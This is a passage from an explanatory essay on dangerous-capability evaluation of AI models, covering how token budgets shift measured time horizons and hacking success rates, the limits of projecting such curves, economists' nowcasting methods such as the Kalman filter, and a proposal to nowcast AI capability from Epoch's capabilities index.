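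The token budget also affects the estimated pace of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Speeding up a 4.7-month doubling time by 60% would shorten it to 2.9 months, and a six-month-old estimate of the frontier would then be too low by a factor of about four instead of 2.4. This calculation is only illustrative, because AISI fitted the 4.7 months to a longer period. Anyone who corrects an old estimate for its age relies on a growth rate measured at a particular budget, often a small one.

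AISI deliberately kept its small cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate horizons at all. Those high success rates are also a reason to doubt the 14-hour figure. When AISI gave that explanation, the longest task in its suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. If the suite hasn't changed much since, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task. It still seems safe to say that a larger token budget lengthens the horizon, but the sevenfold size of the increase is much less certain.

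A second group, Lyptus Research, found something similar when it applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive hacking, with ten professional security experts taking part. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of roughly three hours on a budget of 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that Lyptus then reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures at 10 million tokens, which raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second chance as well as a bigger budget, so some of that gain may be luck. The result is still a fair picture of what a persistent attacker could do, since an attacker also tries again after failing.

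Newer models gain more from large budgets mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, and less because they use fewer tokens for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used tokens more efficiently on four of six benchmarks, but could solve a wider range of tasks on all six. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

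### Reading a curve that is still rising

To judge whether a test stopped too soon, McFadyen and colleagues look at how much the success rate rose over the last doubling of the budget, and convert it to points per tenfold increase:

slope at the cap = (success at cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

They call growth weak if the slope is below one point.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose a tester finds exactly those rates, and success rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. The slope is then about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. Doubling the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens raises the success rate from 24.6% to 30%, a gain of 5.4 points, so the curve is still far from flat. If the trend continues, the model reaches 35% at 100 million tokens and 48% at 500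 million.

If officials regard a 50% success rate as dangerous, the projection reaches that threshold at about 650 million tokens. AISI's most expensive runs, capped at 50 million tokens, cost just under $60 each, so a single attempt at the larger budget would cost less than $800. The score at 2 million tokens had suggested that the model nearly always fails.

The $800 figure is a rough estimate. If the tester ran 71 tasks five times each, as in AISI's set of hacking challenges, there were 355 attempts, and the rise over the last doubling rests on about 19 late successes. Sampling error alone then puts the rise anywhere from 3 to 8 percentage points. With a 3-point rise, the model would need about 5 billion tokens to reach 50%, and each attempt would cost $5,700. With an 8-point rise, it would need about 300 million tokens, at a cost of $360. The true range is probably wider, since five attempts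 at the same task are not independent evidence.

For some decisions this hardly matters. A state could easily afford either sum, so officials worried about states should treat the model as dangerous in both cases. Officials worried about teenagers with a credit card have learned much less. The line also can't be extended very far. At Brown's $10 million, it gives a success rate above 120%, so it has to bend somewhere before that, and a test that stopped at 50 million tokens can't show where.

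*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that the curve can bend early. On open-ended tasks, where solutions can always get better, agents gained quickly at first and then slowed, until continuing one long run did worse than starting several independent ones. Human contestants kept improving faster and faster. A defender of projection can reply that a sensible attacker would notice the slowdown and start again, so testers should project the curve for the best mix of long and repeated runs. That is fair, but testers would then have to measure several curves instead of one.

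### Where a model can't check its own work

Extra attempts only help someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Hacking suits repeated attempts unusually well because an exploit either works or doesn't, and the model can test it within seconds. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, late or noisy.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separated producing a correct answer from selecting it. They saved several candidate programs from each of five cheap models on 100 programming tasks. When they chose among the candidates by running each program on the task's published examples, 453 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the model itself judged the same candidates, only 376 were correct, partly because it sometimes failed to return a usable choice.

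This affects how to read AISI's curves. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even where the model had no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a right answer and then moved away from it. When the researchers split the HealthBench budget ten ways and counted the best result, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. A patient would get that improvement only if someone, such as a doctor, could pick out the best of the ten answers.

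A larger budget can even lower scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a case study in which agents estimated astronomical distances from data. Agents with almost no information about the task scored worse when they had longer to work, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further, while those with a little more information scored better. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on a benchmark of attacks but did not meaningfully improve them on a benchmark of defensive investigation. The defensive result would be bad news for defenders if it held in general, but it comes from one benchmark, and the comparison started from less than a dollar a task.

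View two is much better supported for cyber than for biology. Someone growing a virus gets feedback from a laboratory over days or weeks, and a model can't shorten that wait by using another 50 million tokens. HealthBench is the closest benchmark to biology in these studies, and its scores stayed flat as spending rose. But it consists of medical conversations, and McFadyen and colleagues tried only one scaffold. They warn that the weak result might come from the scaffold or the grading. Nobody has yet shown that more spending raises capability in biology, but this evidence is too weak to rule it out.

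### Paying for the curve

An average run in AISI's March study cost around $10 at 50 million tokens. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would then cost about $3,600 per model, a small sum for a government. Time and access are scarcer than money, because those runs could use up to 18 billion tokens. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks before a release, through one rate-limited connection shared with other testers. It also reports that good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build as the tests grow.

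Serial work takes time, however much testers spend. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second needs almost four months to write a billion. A billion-token run takes less time than that, because token budgets also count what the model reads. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. The gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 was only two and a half months. Once an agent can usefully work for longer than the gap between releases, a full test of one model will finish after its successor is on sale, and testers can only project from the part they had time to run.

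AISI's first answer is to look for a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more computation no longer lets a model complete new tasks. Testers who find it can stop there, because a low score at or above that budget reflects the model more than the cap. AISI is still working out how to define it. On the hacking challenges, it would have to be above 50 million tokens, because all ten models were still improving at that cap. It also has to rise as models improve, and it depends on the scaffold.

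Testers can also avoid unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool reduces the number of runs but doesn't shorten them, so, as AISI acknowledges, a tester who had planned only five long attempts per task will save less than one who had planned a hundred short ones.

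*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens the runs themselves. It trains a program on past runs to predict from an agent's early steps whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the outcome looks settled. On a popular software benchmark, it stopped about 35% of runs early, with 95% of its predictions correct, and shifted each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. That is a good trade for ordinary benchmarking but a riskier one for dangerous capabilities, because the predictor learns to recognize failure from older agents, while the successes AISI cares about are those of newer agents that recover late. It also removed only 26% of the steps, which is too little to offset a tenfold larger budget.

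A gentler method is to treat a run that hits its cap as unfinished instead of failed. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) predict an upper bound on how many steps each task will take before success, and allocate a limited budget to make those bounds as reliable as possible. They prove that the bounds hold at a stated rate even though some runs are cut short. Testers could use this method to decide which tasks deserve a longer run, though it presumably helps little with tasks that no model has ever finished.

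A reliable way to forecast high-budget performance from low-budget runs would help most, and AISI is developing methods for this. The forecast is difficult because the rate at which success rises with the logarithm of the budget differs between benchmarks and between models, so a few low-budget results don't determine the rest of the curve. The newest models have the steepest curves. A forecast based on last year's models would therefore have underestimated this year's, and the error would have been discovered only after someone paid for the high-budget runs.

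## How economists estimate the present from late and revised data

Central banks have to set interest rates before they have official figures on the current state of the economy. The main measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The first official estimate of American GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends, and euro-area figures take two to three weeks longer (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013, *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*). On 25 April, for example, the newest official figure for American GDP still covers October to December. *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues, 2012) contrasts economists, who have to forecast the present and even the recent past, with weather forecasters, who know today's weather and only have to predict tomorrow's.

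The first estimate is also provisional. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe how the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, worked in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It published an estimate 15 days after the quarter ended and revised it at 45 and 75 days. Each July it revised the previous three years, and about every five years it overhauled the whole series. For most kinds of investment, the 15-day estimate used data from only two of the quarter's three months.

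These revisions were large. If the 15-day estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Cleveland Fed, puts the average revision between 1974 and 1984 at 1.6 percentage points, in a period when growth averaged 2.9%. (Both studies used gross national product, a close relative of GDP that was then the headline measure.)

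### Keeping the data of the day

Anyone who wants to judge a past decision or test a forecasting method needs to know which figures were available at the time. Economists call the data as they stood on a given date a vintage. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled a vintage for the middle of every quarter from November 1965 onward. Collecting the data took eight years because old publications often gave revised figures without saying when the revisions had come out. The Philadelphia Fed continues the work in its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which it updates monthly.

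Statisticians revise even the figures for distant years. American business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the first half of the 1990s according to the 1995 vintage, but by only 2.7% according to the 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from a new way of adjusting for prices, which particularly affected computers. A forecaster in 1995 could hardly have predicted that change in method, so researchers have to choose which vintage to treat as the truth when they score a forecast.

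Croushore and Stark also tested whether vintages matter for forecasting. They predicted output growth over the coming year from its last four quarterly values, first with the data available at each date and then with the 1999 data throughout. The typical error was almost the same, at 2.38 percentage points with the old vintages and 2.40 with the revised data. The two sets of forecasts differed at times, such as in 1976, and Croushore and Stark doubted that the overall result would hold for other kinds of model. Because error measures can look deceptively low when researchers use the latest data, as Stark and Croushore (2002) warned in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, a fair test of a method has to use the vintages available at the time.

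### Interest rates and the output gap

Revisions matter more when a decision depends directly on the latest figures. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule for the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate:

rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its trend, or potential, level. With inflation at 3% and output 1% below potential, the rule gives an interest rate of 5%. The rule attracted attention because it seemed to describe what the Federal Reserve had done since 1987.

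*Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides 1997; journal version 2001) recalculated the Taylor rule for 1987 to 1992 using the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had at the time. The recommended interest rate differed from the one based on revised data by up to almost two percentage points. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.58 points, slightly more than the 0.54-point standard deviation of quarterly changes in the actual rate. With the data available at the time, the rule described policy less accurately than simply assuming that the rate would not change.

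The revisions also changed how people interpreted policy. With revised data, the federal funds rate in 1992 seemed to be below the rule's recommendation, and some observers explained that the Federal Reserve was offsetting unusual financial strains. Orphanides found that, given what officials knew at the time, the rate had been above the recommendation throughout the year, because the recovery looked much weaker then than it did later.

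Most of the difference in the average recommendation came from the output gap, which is harder to estimate than output because nobody ever observes potential output. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, published in final form in 2002, tested eight ways of estimating it. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they estimated the gap with the vintage available then, and compared the result with an estimate from data published in early 2000. Four of the eight methods fit a trend line and treat the rest as the gap:

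| How the method draws the trend | Standard deviation of the final gap (points) | Typical revision (points) | Quarters with the wrong sign at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 49% |
| A straight line with a bend in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 22% |
| A curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 35% |
| A moving, smoothed trend | 1.65 | 1.83 | 41% |

In three of these four methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical size of the gap. The straight line was about as accurate as a coin toss at showing whether the economy was above or below potential. The bent line did best, but Orphanides and van Norden helped it by assuming that from 1977 onward, more than three years after the bend, economists would have known exactly where it was.

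More accurate early figures would not have solved the problem. Orphanides and van Norden separated the causes of error by repeating the exercise with the final data, cut off at each date in turn. For the smoothed trend, revisions to published output accounted for a typical error of 0.66 points, and the lack of later quarters accounted for 1.60. When output falls, only later data can show whether it has dipped below its trend or the trend itself has slowed. Two of the eight methods also used inflation to estimate the gap, but they were no more reliable, because they required estimating more relationships from the same short history.

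### News or noise

For output itself, there is a useful test of how much to trust an early figure. Mankiw and Shapiro distinguish two extremes. In one, the early figure equals the final figure plus a measurement error, such as a clerical mistake or an unrepresentative sample. Revisions then remove noise. In the other, the early figure is already the best forecast that anyone could make from the available data, and revisions add news. Write *E* for the early estimate and *F* for the final one:

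noise: *E* = *F* + error, where the error is unrelated to *F*

news: *F* = *E* + surprise, where the surprise is unrelated to *E*

If revisions remove noise, early estimates vary more than final ones, and an unusually high early figure tends to be revised down. If revisions add news, final estimates vary more, and nothing known at the time of the early estimate predicts the revision.

How to read an early figure depends on whether revisions remove noise or add news. Suppose growth averages 3% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and early figures contain noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best estimate then keeps 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of an early figure's distance from the average, so an early figure of 8% should be read as 7%. If revisions are news, 8% is already the best estimate.

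Mankiw and Shapiro applied the test to 29 quarters from 1975 to 1982 and found that revisions were mostly news. The revisions were unrelated to the early estimates but strongly related to the final estimates, and neither interest rates nor share prices helped to predict them. The one exception was the small revision between day 45 and day 75. So the BEA seems to have filled in its missing data about as well as possible, even though the remaining errors were large. But the sample is short, and Croushore and Stark cite later research that found revisions somewhat predictable.

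### From many late series to one estimate

If the official estimate is already efficient when it appears, the room for improvement is in the weeks before. Central banks long filled this gap with judgement and bridge equations, which are regressions of quarterly GDP on one or a few monthly indicators. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007; published 2008) replaced these with a single model that could use about 200 monthly series and update after every release. The Federal Reserve Board had begun a project to apply the model in 2003, and the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund later adopted versions of it.

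The series end on different dates, which economists call the ragged edge. Bańbura and colleagues list the usual publication delays for the American series in their own model. With those delays, a forecaster estimating first-quarter growth on 25 March would have the following:

| Series | Published | Latest period available on 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | 10 days before the month ends | March |
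| Employment | 7 days after the month | February |
| Industrial production | 14 days after | February |
| Household income | 29 days after | January |
| Exports | 43 days after | January |
| GDP | 28 days after the quarter | October to December |

A forecaster could cut every series back to January to make them match, but would then lose the most recent information. The factor model avoids this. It starts from the observation that economic series tend to rise and fall together, so a few unobserved common factors can account for most of their movement. Giannone and colleagues used two factors, and Bańbura and colleagues used one. With one factor *f*, each series *x* follows

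*x* = *μ* + *λf* + *e*

where *μ* is the series' average, *λ* (its loading) measures how strongly it responds to the factor, and *e* is movement peculiar to that series. The factor itself changes gradually:

*f* this period = *a* × *f* last period + *u*

Here *a* measures how much of the factor carries over, and *u* is a new shock.

Giannone and colleagues estimate the model in two steps. First, using only the dates for which every series has a figure, they extract the common movement with principal components, a standard statistical technique. They use it to estimate the loadings and the other fixed numbers. Second, they estimate the factor from the full data, including the ragged edge, with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with new measurements according to how reliable each is. They treat a missing figure as a measurement with infinite noise, so it gets no weight. Bańbura and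 colleagues repeat the two steps until the estimates settle, which also lets them include series that started late.

The Kalman filter alternates between two operations. Let *P* be the variance of the error in the current estimate of the factor, *q* the variance of the shock *u*, and *r* the variance of *e*. The prediction step carries the estimate forward one period:

predicted *f* = *a* × *f*

predicted *P* = *a*² × *P* + *q*

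When a figure arrives, the update step corrects the prediction:

*K* = *λP* / (*λ*²*P* + *r*)

new *f* = predicted *f* + *K* × (*x* − *μ* − *λ* × predicted *f*)

new *P* = (1 − *Kλ*) × *P*

On the right-hand side of these three lines, *P* is the predicted variance. The bracket in the second line is the difference between the published figure and the model's prediction. Economists call this difference the news in the release, extending Mankiw and Shapiro's use of the term from revisions to any new figure. *K* is large when the factor is uncertain and the series is reliable. A regression then converts the factor into GDP growth.

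The remaining problem is the mismatch between monthly data and quarterly growth. Quarterly growth compares one three-month total with the previous one, so it depends on the growth rates of five months, weighted approximately 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The first month of the quarter has the largest weight. By the end of that month, the months that account for two-thirds of the weight are over, even if statisticians haven't published all their data. None of the months that determine the next quarter's growth has finished by then, which probably helps explain why that quarter's growth is so much harder to forecast.

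### A small example

Suppose one factor, *f*, drives the economy, and GDP growth is 2 + 2*f* per cent. Each quarter, 80% of the factor carries over from the last (*a* = 0.8), and the shocks to it have a variance *q* of 0.36. Last quarter's estimate of the factor was −0.5, with a variance of 0.25. The prediction step gives a factor of −0.4 with a variance of 0.52, so the first nowcast of GDP growth is 1.2%.

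The employment report comes first. The model treats monthly job growth, in thousands, as 150 + 100*f* plus noise with variance *r* = 5,200. With *f* at −0.4, it predicts 110,000 new jobs. The report shows 190,000, so the news is +80. *K* is 52/10,400, or 0.005, so the factor rises by 0.005 × 80 = 0.4, to zero, and the nowcast rises to 2.0%.

Next comes a business survey, whose index is modeled as 50 + 4*f* with a variance of 6.24. The model now predicts 50, but the actual index is 48. *K* is 0.1, so the 2-point shortfall lowers the factor by 0.2 and the nowcast falls to 1.6%.

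| Release | Predicted | Published | News | Weight (points of GDP growth per unit) | Change in nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (thousands) | 110 | 190 | +80 | 0.01 | +0.8 |
| Survey (index) | 50 | 48 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Each change in the nowcast is the news multiplied by a weight. Bańbura and colleagues give the general formula for several figures released together:

change in nowcast = sum of (weight × news)

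The formula lets a forecaster explain exactly why an estimate moved. If the survey had read 46 the month before, newspapers would have reported an improvement, but the nowcast would still have fallen because the model had predicted a bigger one. The formula assumes that old figures stay the same, so the forecaster has to track the effect of revisions separately.

How much each release changes the nowcast depends on the order in which the releases arrive. If the survey had come first, the model would have predicted 48.4, the news would have been only −0.4, and the nowcast would have fallen by about 0.1 points. The employment report would then have added about 0.5 points, and the final nowcast would still have been 1.6%. Giannone and colleagues found this effect in the American data. Industrial production is closely tied to GDP, but it hardly improved the nowcast because earlier releases had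 already provided most of the same information. The Philadelphia survey, which only collects firms' views on how business is going, improved the nowcast a great deal because it came out early.

The variance of the factor fell from 0.52 to 0.156 over the two releases, and it would have fallen by the same amount whatever the figures had been. In this basic form of the filter, a surprising figure moves the nowcast further but doesn't increase its uncertainty.

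### Two nowcasts from the Federal Reserve system

Two regional Federal Reserve banks have published well-known nowcasts of American GDP, using different methods. The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast uses a factor model like the one above and shows how much the news in each data release changed the estimate. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow separately estimates components of GDP, such as consumer spending, investment and trade, and adds them together much as the BEA does.

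GDPNow can therefore pick up a swing in one component, such as a sudden fall in stocks of unsold goods, that a factor model would treat as specific to one series. But an odd figure for imports or stocks can also move its GDP estimate a long way, even when the rest of the economy is steady. A single odd figure affects the factor model less, but that model can miss a real change in GDP that doesn't show up in the other series.

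### How accurate nowcasts have been

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on the 40 quarters from 1995 to 2004. They compared it with a naive forecast that growth would always equal its past average, and with a survey of professional forecasters. The table gives the average squared error divided by the naive forecast's, so a figure below 1 is an improvement on the naive forecast.

| Quarter being estimated | Factor model | Professional forecasters |
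|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Next | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Two ahead | 1.10 | 1.29 |
| Three ahead | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Four ahead | 1.18 | 1.36 |

A 9% lower average squared error means the typical error is about 5% smaller, a modest gain for a model with 200 series. But the test used a nowcast made early in the quarter's second month, just after the first employment report covering the quarter. Before that report, the model did worse than the naive forecast, and afterwards it improved as more data arrived. Neither the model nor the professionals could beat the naive forecast when predicting later quarters.

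This test used revised data, because old vintages did not exist for all 200 series. Bańbura and colleagues ran a stricter test for 1995 to 2010, using 24 series and the actual vintages for most of them. They confirmed that nowcasts improve as the quarter goes on and that surveys help most early on. Daily share prices, interest rates and exchange rates did not make the nowcast more precise. In their review of the wider literature, they conclude that automatic models do about as well as institutions that add expert judgement. That is probably the strongest point in the method's favour, since a model costs little to run and its users can explain every change in its estimate.

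Early estimates are less accurate in crises. The BEA's first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed output falling at an annual rate of 3.8%, but later revisions put the decline at more than 8%. A nowcast that matched the first estimate would have missed over half of the decline. Bańbura and colleagues note that different versions of the factor model diverged more in that recession than before it, which they take as a reason to average several versions.

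In the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, GDPNow at one point estimated that output was falling at an annual rate of about 53%. Just before the first official estimate, it put the fall at about 32%, close to the official 32.9%. Adding up the components of GDP worked well once the data were in, but two months earlier the estimate had been off by about 20 points. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data volatile, and resumed it two years later with a redesigned model. In 2013, Bańbura and colleagues had already named changing volatility and rare large shocks as problems for future research.

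### What the method depends on

Nowcasters can learn from their mistakes because the BEA eventually measures GDP. They need past GDP figures to fit the regression that turns the factor into a growth estimate, and to check how accurate their nowcasts were. Nobody measures the output gap, so economists can see that their estimates of it keep changing but can't establish which method is right. Even GDP figures change when statisticians change their definitions.

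The model also needs a long history in which the relationships between series stay much the same. Giannone and colleagues had 13 years of monthly data before the first quarter they tried to nowcast. Economists may take years to recognize that a relationship has changed, as they did with the slowdown in trend growth after 1973.

Finally, the method relies on a fixed release calendar. Agencies publish employment figures on the scheduled day whether the news is good or bad, so a gap only means that a figure isn't due yet, and the Kalman filter can safely give the missing figure no weight. If agencies held back their worst figures, a gap would be a sign of bad news, and a model that ignored it would be too optimistic.

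## View three: estimate current capability continuously, as economists do with output

The case for nowcasting is that a decision made today depends on some estimate of current capability, so someone should make that estimate openly, with all the available evidence and with error bars. Anyone who relies on an old test result without adjusting it is already making such an estimate. They are assuming that capability has not improved since the test and that the result is as certain now as it was then, and few people would choose those assumptions if they had to write them down.

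The method treats capability as a quantity that nobody can observe directly, just as economists treat the common factor behind their data. Benchmark scores and time horizons are noisy measurements of it. Between measurements, the forecaster raises the estimate at the usual rate of progress. When a new measurement arrives, the forecaster uses the economists' filter to correct the estimate.

Evidence keeps arriving between tests, and the first two views make little use of it. A developer following view one waits for the next retest, and a spending curve covers only the model and scaffold tested. When Cotra made forecasts for 2026 early that year, the trend since 2019 implied that the longest time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by December. About a month later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra's software forecasts already felt much too conservative. A nowcaster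 would have raised the estimate the day METR's score came out, but by less than the full amount because the error bars were so wide.

A nowcast could also help decide when to retest, the problem raised in view one. Instead of waiting six months, a developer could retest as soon as the estimated chance that a threshold had been crossed rose above, say, 5%. The retest would come sooner after a surprising release and later after a quiet spell. An official who distrusts a particular result could also see how much that result had changed the estimate and exclude it.

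### The parts that exist

Several groups have built parts of a nowcast of dangerous capability, but nobody appears to have published a full one. A full nowcast would combine several kinds of evidence, update as new evidence arrives, and give the probability that a dangerous threshold has been passed.

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of general capability and a trend line through it. METR publishes time horizons with its analysis code and raw data. It labels its results by version so readers can tell scores on the original task suite from those on the larger current one. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* regularly measures how well leading models find software vulnerabilities and how far they get through a simulated intrusion.

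Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch's index. According to the system card (a report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Economists test their nowcasts in much the same way.

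Anthropic released the index values only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, reads the values off the chart and uses them to predict time horizons for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. METR had no score for Opus 4.7 as of its May update, so the prediction for that model was a small nowcast, an early estimate of a score that was not yet available.

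The design below combines these parts with the economists' filter. Its components are in use, but the full design is a proposal with no track record.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which measures both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can apply to puzzles as well as players.

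The equation comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For model *m* on benchmark *b*,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = *α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the predicted score is 50%. A steep slope means the score rises from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability, as happens when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. METR's time-horizon formula uses the same S-shaped curve. METR measures difficulty in human working time, while the index estimates it from the scores.

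Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so B's capability is 2. B scores 12% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 units above B's capability, at 4. If model C scores 50% on the harder benchmark, C's capability is 4. B's two scores put A and C on the same scale even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

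With real data the slopes are unknown too, so one shared model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with three or fewer scores. Their program starts with a guess for every capability, difficulty and slope, then adjusts them together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. By June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

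The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single value means nothing by itself, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

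Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The newest benchmarks also probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet. Even so, the index predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

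To measure the index's uncertainty, Epoch AI refits it on 500 resampled versions of the data. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the data of 1 September 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Anthropic's index is also less certain at the top of the scale, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI also fits straight lines through the models that set a new record on release. The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles about every four months at the faster rate and every ten months at the slower one.

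The published line extends past its last data point, Fable 5 in June 2026. For 3 December 2026 it gives 168.8, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record-setting model. This is a limited nowcast, because it continues the trend without using new evidence. The line rose by 2.5 points between 9 June and 13 August, although none of the models released in that period that Epoch had scored beat Fable 5. A full nowcast would have included those models' scores and probably risen by less.

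### From general capability to cyber capability

A forecaster who cares about hacking can build a narrower index. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a modified version of the same method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A forecaster relying on drift alone would have underestimated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

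Building that index took a lot of judgement about the data. Some benchmarks counted a model's average success on one attempt, while others gave credit for one success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts. AISI had reported that Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in three of ten attempts, but not the average number of steps completed, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known weakness. The index is a much weaker guide to how well models find new weaknesses, since no unsaturated benchmark measures how well they do so from source code.

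This cyber index could serve as the factor in a nowcast. Expensive tests, such as full cyber ranges and trials with human novices, would take the place of GDP, since their results arrive late but come closer to measuring the harm itself. The forecaster would use past results to estimate how the index relates to success on those tests, though few such results exist. Epoch's domain scores cover mathematics, software engineering and cyber, so a nowcast for biology would need a new index. It would still be unclear how well any such index tracks real danger.

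### Other evidence and how it would enter

The table lists the main candidates. The delays are rough.

| Input | How often | Delay | What it tells the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark scores | With each release, then as outsiders rerun the tests | Days to weeks | Level of capability |
| Time horizons | Irregularly, for selected models | Weeks, sometimes months | Level of capability |
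| Prices per token | Any day | None | How much computation a given budget buys |
| Pretraining loss | Once per large training run, if the developer shares it | Known before release, but rarely published | Contribution of the first stage of training |
| Developers' disclosures | With each release, plus periodic reports | Weeks to months | Unreleased models and the pace of research |
| Incident and vulnerability reports | Continuously | Weeks to months | Capability in use, mixed with how much people use it |

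Benchmark scores fit the economists' factor model easily, because the index equation already links them to capability. The equation also shows how noisy each score is as a reading of capability. For small errors,

error in capability = error in score / (*α* × *s* × (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the score as a fraction. At a score of 95%, a given error in the score shifts the capability estimate about five times as far as it would at 50%. The variance is then about 28 times as large, so the filter gives the score very little weight. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for people who design benchmarks. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

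The nowcast uses the logarithm of each time horizon. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 18 index points at the launch conversion. That implies a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, compared with about 2 for recent frontier models on Epoch's index. The time horizon would therefore get less weight than Epoch's index, even though it is easier to interpret.

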